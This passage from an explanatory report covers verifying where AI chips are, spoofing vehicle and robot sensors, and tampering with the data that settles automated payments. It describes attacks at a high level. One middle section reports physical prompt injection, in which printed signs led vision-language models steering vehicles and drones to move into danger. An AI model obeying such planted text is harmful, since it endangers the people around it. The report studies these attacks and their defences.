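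A simpler solution is to give the device a secret key. The accomplices succeed because anyone who has the whole question can work out the answer, but they can't answer a question that requires the device's key. *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (2010) showed that secure verification is possible if the device can keep data secret. *Towards practical quantum position verification* (Cowperthwaite, Kent and Pitalúa-García, 2023) developed a version whose position check needs no quantum signals. The verifiers and the device share a list of secret strings in advance. A verifier sends the first part of a string as the question, and the device returns the second part.

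Cowperthwaite and colleagues assume that the person beside the device is honest and that outsiders can't read its secrets even if they move it. But a smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time to open it. They also point out that such a check locates the tag, not the thing it is attached to. This is less of a problem for AI chips, because the key is built into the chip that does the computing. But if somebody copied the key, a decoy in Malaysia could answer the landmarks while the real chip worked in China.

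### Recognising a chip without a key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) cite Nvidia documentation to show that the security system behind the keys isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences.

In one test, many parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order they reach it in varies from chip to chip. A random number, called the seed, changes the conditions of the race. Before the chip is sold, someone would record its results for many seeds. The server would later pick an unused seed, so the chip's holder couldn't replay an old result.

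Tee and Happel ran the test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs for each. Matching a new fingerprint against the recorded ones identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two new runs raised this to 100%.

This is good evidence that chips of the same model differ measurably, but nobody in the experiment tried to imitate a chip. Tee and Happel leave open whether an adversary could simulate one quickly enough, and whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

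The computing time also makes distance harder to measure. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light in fibre to travel 290,000 km and back, so the landmark would need a figure for the computing time to subtract. If that time varied by just 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that a holder could hide a move in this variation, or gain time by making the test run faster.

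### Chips that never answer

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine the other two assumptions in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. An adversary who takes over a landmark can falsify the measured times directly, whatever the chip does. A chip in a crate can't respond, so the method provides little information between export and installation. This gap is serious because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer.

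A central register of chips and their expected locations would make it easier to notice a chip that never answered. IAPS also counts a chip that stops answering as grounds for an investigation. But the timing check alone doesn't stop an unresponsive chip from computing. IAPS mentions that chips could be designed to slow down or switch off unless someone can verify their location, and leaves the details to other work.

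Inspectors can look for missing chips in person, but people can deceive them too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle chips to China and used non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. The replicas allegedly had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and stood in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

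If the allegation is true, the inspectors were reading stickers, which were in the right place. A replica with no working chip couldn't have signed a random number, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether equipment works, and suggest that a signed answer from a powered-on chip is stronger confirmation than a serial number. However, an inspector can find an unplugged chip, which a landmark can't.

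Another proposal is to recall randomly chosen chips. The holder would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would be hard to do from the wrong country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of roughly nine in every 2,000 a year in one study, so occasional requests would add little work. Embassy staff would still have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

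### Whether it is feasible

Avellar and Grunewald rate the timing method as highly effective and think it could be in place in about a year. They estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is working on its own, which uses communication delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible, but expects it to take two to four years and calls it relatively imprecise. The cost estimates come from IAPS, which employs Grunewald and supports the idea, so an independent estimate would be useful.

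The chip industry is more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

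The prototype and Nvidia's own project strongly suggest that the basic method is feasible, but whether it would withstand a determined government is much less clear. IAPS says that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the results, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering by such adversaries as an open problem. The method looks more useful for raising the risk and expense of ordinary smuggling than for proving where a hostile state keeps its chips.

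Another objection is that foreign buyers may distrust chips that an American company can locate, and may buy from competitors such as Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. The timing method needs neither, but that may not reassure customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The original May 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by the Office of Representative Huizenga, gave the US Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported chips. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed timed answers to a landmark as only one option, alongside periodic audits and certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips.

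The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), extends the deadline to one year and lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a holder could have time to prepare. The certificates are also weak because they rely on the word of a company that may have something to hide.

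In early December 2026 the bill gained momentum after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about the diversion of chips to China. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bill and that it went into the House's final version of the annual defence bill. On 8 December, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Act was not yet law on 9 December, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days.

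## How are the sensors of vehicles, robots and plants deceived?

Sensors have to detect things like stop signs, pedestrians and pallets of food from light, sound or heat, which other people can also produce or redirect. Such things can't prove their identity by signing a random number, as a chip can. An attacker can place something misleading in the scene, cause a false reading inside the sensor, or change the data after an accurate measurement.

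### Altered signs and mirrors

Much of the research on altered scenes concerns traffic signs. Researchers print patterns that leave a sign readable to people but make recognition software miss it or mistake it for another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving conditions.

Attacks succeeded much less often in a test on more cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published methods of using patterns to hide signs from four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against recognition models that the patterns weren't designed for. On the real cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern failed every time, so the overall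 success rate was 6.67%. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and judged success by the car's display, so the results don't show how the cars would behave in traffic.

Memory may explain part of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers had taken it away a minute earlier. Suppose a car has $n$ chances to recognise a sign, and an attack works on each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

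$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{show a false sign}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time succeeds overall only 11% of the time, because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. Memory makes false signs more effective, though, and one that works only 20% of the time succeeds overall 89% of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less.

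Altered scenes can also mislead lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to make a lidar report nonexistent objects or miss real ones. The lidar timed its pulses correctly, but the mirrors had diverted them from a straight path. In controlled experiments and simulations, the mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and triggered dangerous manoeuvres.

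### Misleading text

Robots steered by vision-language models can read, so a written message can mislead them too. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small robotic vehicle that needed to stop because another vehicle was in its way. They added a printed sign telling it to proceed and photographed the scene from different positions and in different light. The table shows how often each model chose to go forward.

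| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one example, GPT-4o identified a collision risk but took the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. In a separate simulation, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other roof marking it as safe for landing. The drone then chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

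Attacks succeeded less often on other tasks. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) ran 5,670 trials in which models planned how a robot should sort objects. Misleading text succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Burbano and colleagues' rates may be higher partly because they searched for the most effective wording and appearance. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may respond differently.

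One simple defence is to mask any text before the model sees the image. The sorting study tested this and two other simple defences, and found that they can reduce the risk substantially, though each has drawbacks. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows the drawback of masking, using a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The arm ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was still wet, and it refused a legitimate request when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". Masking all text would have prevented the second mistake but made the first unavoidable. The 2026 paper's own system, which judges whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly.

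Self-driving cars face the same difficulty with road workers who hold up signs. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to decide whether an instruction makes sense given its situation and task. Bengio and colleagues proposed distinguishing "someone claimed x" from "x is true" in training data, and the same distinction applies here. A camera that photographs the words "safe to land" records the sign accurately, but the image is only evidence that somebody wrote those words.

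### False light in a lidar

Sensors often respond to signals that their designers didn't intend them to measure. In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these responses out-of-band. For example, a microphone may pick up ultrasound, which people can't hear, and some microphones respond to laser light.

Lidar has a simpler weakness. A basic lidar can't distinguish its own echo from the same kind of light sent by somebody else's laser.

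Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested this on a private road. A person drove a car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian at the roadside while a device beside the road directed laser light at the car's lidar. The researchers tried two lidars, one of which had pulse fingerprinting, which varies the interval between pulses so that the lidar can recognise its own. The table gives the share of cases in which the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the runs at 60 km/h.

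| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: normal | No fingerprinting: attack | Fingerprinting: normal | Fingerprinting: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, not counting reaction time. Without fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian until the vehicle was almost that close. With fingerprinting, the attack worked well at long range but made no visible difference at 20 to 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack.

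The researchers also tested an Autoware-driven vehicle, but only at low speed. At 5 km/h, it crashed into an inflatable car that it had stopped for in the normal run. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used false light to disrupt how a robot works out its own position from lidar. In real-world trials on one lidar model, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three positioning programs.

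Hiding an object in this way resembles jamming, but it can go unnoticed because software can mistake missing lidar points for an empty road. Sato and colleagues point out that their attack leaves a distinctive random pattern that a vehicle should be able to detect. They recommend that manufacturers add checks for this pattern, and suggest that slowing down would probably help when a check fails.

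### Teaching a lidar to recognise its own pulses

Manufacturers introduced pulse fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with each other, so it is weak as a security feature. If an attacker floods the sensor with pulses, some pairs will have the right interval by chance. More elaborate patterns would be harder to match, but sending twice as many pulses would double the laser's power output, which could endanger people's eyes.

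Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, get more information from the same two pulses by also varying their relative brightness. For each shot, the lidar picks a random interval $\Delta t$ and brightness ratio $r$. It accepts a returning pair with measured values $\Delta\hat{t}$ and $\hat{r}$ only if

$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t| \leq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat{r} - r| \leq \epsilon$$

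where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the journey. If false pairs matched the interval 30% of the time and the ratio 10% of the time, independently, only 3% would pass both tests.

In an indoor experiment with a pedestrian target 40 metres away, the lidar kept 73% of its measurements under attack with the method and none without it. The result is promising, but the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the brightness check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has yet to do this in real time. The method also wouldn't stop somebody from relaying the lidar's own pulses, which would carry the correct fingerprint. Signed satellite data is similarly vulnerable to somebody rebroadcasting genuine signals.

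### Sound and motion sensors

False radio signals don't affect inertial sensors, but sound can. Many of these sensors contain tiny parts that vibrate in response to sound at certain pitches, which makes the sensor register movement that isn't happening.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect against drones that follow a person or vehicle by camera. A motorised mount keeps the camera steady by turning it against any rotation that its motion sensor reports. When sound produces a false reading, the mount corrects for a rotation that didn't occur and points the camera the wrong way. The tracking software can then lose its target or start following somebody else. The yacht's crew in the 2013 GPS experiment similarly corrected for a drift that hadn't happened.

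In simulation, the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials. The drone switched to the wrong target in 75.0% and lost its target in 18.6%. Physical tests on a commercial drone, some of them in flight, had an overall success rate of 95.5%. However, the main scenario requires somebody to attach a device to the drone beforehand and study an identical camera mount. It also assumes an open area with no other people or vehicles near the target. The researchers also tested a version with fewer requirements and reported the problem to the manufacturer.

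Better sensor design can reduce the problem at its source. Another survey titled *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists defences including physical isolation and software that filters out the false vibration. Some flight controllers carry several motion sensors that resonate at different pitches, so one sound is less likely to affect them all.

### Stuxnet and checks against a physical model

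Protecting the sensor doesn't help if somebody replaces its readings later. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. While it interfered with the machines, it played back readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. A security company in Belarus discovered the malware in 2010 on a customer's computers, not through the plant's readings.

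One defence is to calculate what the readings should be. A model of the plant takes the commands sent to the machines and predicts the next reading $\hat{y}_k$. The system then compares this with the reading $y_k$ that it receives and raises an alarm if

$$|y_k - \hat{y}_k| > h$$

where $h$ allows for errors in the sensor and the model. Suppose the cold store warms by 1 °C an hour without cooling, and $h$ is 1 °C. If somebody switches the compressors off and replays a steady 3 °C, the prediction passes 4 °C after an hour and the alarm goes off. This is much sooner than waiting for the food to spoil, but an error that stays below 1 °C would go unnoticed.

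The check relies on knowing what the compressors are really doing. If the false data also shows them running normally, the model will predict 3 °C, which matches the recording. Control engineers have proposed making small, unpredictable changes to the commands and checking that the readings respond. The agent might run the compressors for an extra ten minutes at a random time and look for a slight dip in temperature, which yesterday's recording wouldn't contain. However, the method fails if whoever is falsifying the readings can see the commands and calculate the right response.

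Vehicles can use similar checks. Zhang and colleagues describe software that looks for objects that move in physically implausible ways, or for lidar points that should be hidden behind something else. These checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare.

### What a signed photograph proves

Signing each reading as it leaves the sensor would also make it harder to replace. An attacker could still replay an old reading, because its signature stays valid, so the signed message must also include a time or a counter. The signing has to happen before the data reaches any computer that an attacker controls.

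Such signatures don't always prove that a camera captured everything in a photograph. Under the C2PA standard, a camera can attach content credentials, a signed record of where an image came from. Nikon (2025) released this feature for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered a flaw that let the camera sign a photograph made partly from an image without credentials.

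Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users it would stop issuing new certificates, according to an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon also confirmed that it would revoke all the certificates already issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. But revocation protects only people whose checking software looks for it. heise online's *Photo news* noted that some checking websites still accepted the falsified images.

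A genuine camera signed something it shouldn't have, so nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key. Fixing that flaw leaves a more basic limit, because even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a printed photograph, or of a debris-covered roof with a notice saying it is safe. The signature authenticates the device and the file, but doesn't show whether somebody arranged the scene.

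### Laboratory results and deployed vehicles

A false reading has to get through software that smooths, tracks and cross-checks its inputs before it can affect a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and found that researchers often tested simplified systems. Only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning were tested on a system that combines several kinds of sensor. One published attack made prediction software predict that a parked car would move. Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, may not predict the movement of such slow objects, so the attack might have no effect on it.

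The tests on production cars support this caution, since most of the sign attacks failed. But one car missed a stop sign every time, so a low average success rate doesn't mean that every model is safe. The lidar results are harder to judge. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their attack on public roads, but they acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar.

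Outside research, the clearest cases are Stuxnet and the false satellite positions that affect aircraft and ships every day. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco used a cruder form of scene tampering, immobilising robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The attacks that use lasers, sound or printed instructions appear to be known so far only from experiments and demonstrations.

Motive and effort probably explain the difference as much as the strength of vehicles' defences does. One satellite spoofer can mislead every receiver within hundreds of kilometres, and armed forces have a strong reason to run one. A laser attack has to track the lidar on one moving car, and someone who only wants to stop that car can use a traffic cone.

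## What happens when one gauge or one price decides a payment?

Automatic payments give people an ordinary financial motive to tamper with sensors, whereas few people would profit from confusing a stranger's lidar. If a contract pays out when a gauge passes 18 °C, anyone who holds it can make money by warming the gauge.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events such as a city's highest temperature on a given day. In early April 2026, it settled its bets on Paris temperatures using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

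The station's temperature reading jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the day's high. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8 °C and fallen to 16.9 °C before it climbed to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the analytics firm Bubblemaps, which said that no other station in the area recorded the rise.

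One account had bet $119, 20 times its usual amount, that the day's high would not be 18 °C. It made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times its stake, and the owner later deleted the account. Reports disagree about the winnings on 6 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, reports $14,000 for one user, while Euronews (2026) reports almost €30,000. The two days' contracts attracted a total of about $1.4 million in bets.

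After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd readings, is convinced that somebody manipulated them. The bets are suspicious, but they don't show who changed the reading or how. Users of online forums speculated that it was done with a hairdryer or a lighter. The authorities had neither identified a suspect nor confirmed a method when Particle News' *France probes suspected tampering of Paris airport weather sensor* summarised the case that spring, and no later announcement appears to have changed this.

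On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget airport. This removed the motive to tamper at Charles de Gaulle, but a single station still decided the bets. In July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

### Rain gauges in Colorado

A similar case in Colorado ended in guilty pleas. The US government funds crop insurance that pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others covered or damaged rain gauges in southeastern Colorado so they recorded too little rain. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather and ocean agency.

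*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reports that a court sentenced Jagers to six months in prison and Esch to two, and ordered them to repay a combined $3.1 million. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, which remain allegations except for what the two men admitted in their pleas. The estate of a private whistleblower who had sued on the government's behalf will receive about $500,000.

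The Colorado tampering went on for almost a year, while each jump in Paris happened within a single evening. One reason is that the insurance depended on rainfall over a period, and the bets depended on a daily maximum.

### Why the choice of statistic matters

Suppose a reading is too high by $\Delta$ for a time $\tau$, and a contract uses the mean over a longer period $T$. The mean then rises by

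$$\Delta \cdot \frac{\tau}{T}$$

A 4 °C jump that lasts 12 minutes raises the 24-hour mean by only about 0.03 °C, but it can raise the daily maximum by the full 4 °C. The table assumes the jump happens at the warmest time of day.

| Daily statistic | Change caused by the jump |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 °C |
| Midpoint between maximum and minimum | 2 °C |
| Mean of all readings | 0.03 °C |
| Median of all readings | None |

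The median doesn't move because those 12 minutes were already in the warmer half of the day's readings. The midpoint is included because many weather services publish it as the "mean temperature". A contract that refers to the mean without defining it could therefore be 60 times as sensitive to a brief jump as its author expects.

To raise the true 24-hour mean by 1 °C, someone would have to keep the gauge 4 °C too warm for six hours, which gives other people much longer to notice. Rain totals are also hard to shift. If 60 mm of rain normally falls in 12 equal showers, hiding one shower lowers the total by only 8%.

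The payment rule also affects how much someone can gain from a false reading. When the temperature is close to the threshold, a tenth of a degree can decide whether an all-or-nothing contract pays. If the payment instead rises gradually with the temperature, a small false increase in the reading earns only a small amount.

The statistic that is hardest to tamper with isn't always the right one, though. A fruit grower who wants insurance against frost cares about the coldest hour of the night, which barely changes a 24-hour mean. Averaging protects the contract from tampering, but it measures something other than the grower's loss.

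### Data oracles and thinly traded prices

Many automatic payments run on smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold money and release it when a condition is met. These programs cannot directly access outside information, so they rely on a data oracle, a service that supplies facts such as prices or temperatures.

An oracle can report a price correctly and still cause a false payment if somebody has moved the price. Thinly traded assets are the easiest to manipulate because a modest purchase can raise their price a lot. Suppose a borrower owns tokens worth $1 million, and $200,000 of buying raises their price fivefold. A lending program that accepts the new price values the tokens at $5 million. If it lends up to 80% of that value, the borrower can take out $4 million and never repay it. When the price falls back, the lender is left with tokens worth $1 million.

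Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, lost $110 million in October 2022. Prosecutors accused a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, of driving up the price of the platform's own token, MNGO, on other exchanges. Mango's software then valued Eisenberg's position at the inflated price and let him withdraw other customers' money against it.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation, but a federal judge overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the judge set aside the commodities fraud and manipulation convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors hadn't shown enough of a connection to New York, where they brought the case. The firm says the judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud,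 the remaining charge, because the smart contract was automatic, so Eisenberg could not have influenced it with false representations.

The ruling doesn't legalize moving a price to trigger a payment. Its first ground concerns only where prosecutors may hold a trial. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the court judged the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its effect on the broader market, regardless of what Mango's own rules allowed. Prosecutors appealed in 2026, arguing that the acquittal "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeal appears to be undecided.

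The difference between the Colorado and Mango cases is a problem for anyone who relies on the law to deter tampering. The Colorado farmers created false rainfall records, which is a familiar kind of fraud. In the Mango case the trades were real, and the program that paid out had no rule against accepting a price that somebody had just pushed up.

### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

Bitcoin's price is far harder to move than MNGO's, but a contract can make a very small movement valuable. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied Bitcoin trading as these contracts closed.

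The contract took its prices from Chainlink, an oracle that combines data from many exchanges in three stages. Several firms each calculate an average price across the exchanges they cover, giving larger trades more weight. Independent operators then each take the median of the firms' figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results.

A median is little affected by a few bad reports. If five sources report 100, 100, 101, 101 and 500, the mean is about 180 but the median is 101. A median offers no protection when the price has really moved on every exchange. Traders quickly exploit any price gap between exchanges, so a large purchase on one soon affects the rest. The price on Binance, the largest exchange, usually stayed within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's. This produces a common-mode error, in which the sources agree because they are all correctly reporting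 a price that somebody has pushed.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds before each close was about 50% higher than before any of these contracts existed. The increase was almost four times as large when the two sides of the bet were nearly even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to change the result. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would normally last.

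Dai and colleagues then singled out the tenth of contracts with the most lopsided trading in those last ten seconds, relative to the few minutes before, and labeled these 1,613 contracts manipulated. When the late trading went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in the other contracts.

Some late trading could have an innocent explanation. Firms that sell the contracts might buy or sell Bitcoin to protect themselves against losses. The researchers reply that such a firm has almost nothing to protect when one side is already 90% certain to win, and that it would normally build up its position gradually. Sudden news could also cause heavy trading and overturn a result, so some of the 1,613 contracts may be mislabelled, though there is no reason to expect news to arrive mainly when a bet is undecided.

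The money went mostly from ordinary users to a small group. In the contracts labelled manipulated, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts gained $8.2 million over eight weeks, while ordinary users lost $7.6 million. The gain is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose those accounts for having made at least $2,000 in these contracts. The same accounts roughly broke even in all the others, which is more telling. The totals exclude fees and any losses the accounts made on their Bitcoin trades.

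### Averages, longer contracts and disputes

On 7 August 2026, Polymarket changed how it settles these bets. Polymarket says it replaced the "single price snapshot" for both the opening and the closing price with a time-weighted average from Chainlink. At first, the average covered the last 30 seconds for five-minute contracts and the last 60 seconds for longer ones. A week later, Polymarket extended the 30-second average to 60 seconds.

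The formula for the daily mean temperature also applies here. A push that lasts ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the latest price. If Bitcoin spends 50 seconds $20 below the level it needs to reach and then ten seconds $30 above it, the latest price is above that level, but the 60-second average is still about $12 below it.

| Closing price used | Relative to the required level | Winning side |
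|---|---|---|
| Last price | $30 above | Up |
| 60-second average | About $12 below | Down |
| 60-second median | $20 below | Down |

A $20 rise is enough to change the winner if the last price is used, but if the average is used, the price would have to rise by $120 for those ten seconds.

The method worked well. In the 79 days before the change, late trading against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning overturned the result 27% of the time. Afterwards it did so 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% in contracts without a late burst. Dai and colleagues also followed 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated contracts before the change and found that they made $8,000 from such contracts in the 79 days after it. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked the accounts for their past profits and only 323 of them kept trading.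 The rates of overturned results don't have this problem. The researchers found little sign that anyone had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

Averaging makes the price less current. The prices in a 60-second average are 30 seconds old on average, so if Bitcoin climbs steadily by $60 during the last minute, the average is $30 below the closing price. Averaging also gives less weight to a genuine late jump. In the table, both the average and the median give "down" as the result, even if real news caused the rise. The median discounts late jumps more, since it ignores any change that lasts less than half the window.

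A longer contract also helps, because the price has more time to move away from the starting level before anyone pushes it. The paper's model treats trading as a sequence of buy and sell orders, in which a final push matters only if the earlier orders have nearly cancelled out. If each order were a coin toss, buys and sells would cancel exactly 50% of the time after two orders, 25% after ten and 8% after a hundred. The chance falls faster when some traders know the asset's true value, because they all trade in the same direction. In practice, Polymarket's 15-minute contract was associated with only a 7% increase in late order flow, even before the switch to averages. The drawback of a longer contract is a longer wait for the result.

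US regulators have approved all-or-nothing contracts on the Nasdaq-100 share index that take both precautions. The contracts run for at least a week and settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which combines many orders into one price.

Another approach is to let people challenge a result before anyone is paid. For some markets, Polymarket uses a system called UMA, where someone proposes the outcome and others have a limited time to dispute it. Disputed outcomes go to a vote, which can take more than one round. Polymarket moved its price bets to Chainlink in September 2025 partly to avoid such delays and disputes, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket just made Bitcoin bets settle instantly with Chainlink upgrade*. A five-minute bet would be much less attractive if the winners had to wait hours for their money.

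Disputes also arise when nobody has tampered with anything. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes markets where somebody proposed a result based on an official source's first figures, such as early race results that were still open to review. Waiting for the final figures avoids these disputes. But a challenge can correct a false reading only if the rules let people question the source. If the rules say that the station's reading decides the bet, a challenger can't overturn the result by proving that the rest of Paris was cooler.

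### Comparing the stake with the cost

Whether tampering pays can be written as a simple inequality. A person who cares only about money has a reason to tamper if

$$p\,V > C + F$$

where $V$ is the gain if the payment changes, $p$ is the chance that it changes and nobody reverses it, $C$ is the cost of altering the input and $F$ is the expected penalty. Averaging and challenges lower $p$, and limits on the size of a bet lower $V$. Better-protected instruments raise $C$, and prosecutions raise $F$.

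| Case | Known sum | What changing the input took |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | $21,398 profit on one bet | Unconfirmed, but only one station's reading had to change |
| Colorado | $3.1 million in restitution | Interfering with gauges over almost a year |
| Mango Markets | $110 million withdrawn | Enough buying to raise the price of a thinly traded token |
| Five-minute Bitcoin bets | $5,096 average gain per manipulated contract | A burst of trading in the last ten seconds |

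The Bitcoin case shows that comparing the size of a bet with the size of the market behind it can be misleading. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts. Moving the larger market to profit from the smaller one could still make sense, because only the last few seconds matter and a trader who buys Bitcoin still owns it afterwards. If someone buys $300,000 of Bitcoin and sells it for 0.03% less, they lose $90 plus fees. Dai and colleagues didn't measure what the trades cost, so this example is only illustrative, but it suggests why a gain of a few thousand dollars could be enough to make moving the price worthwhile.

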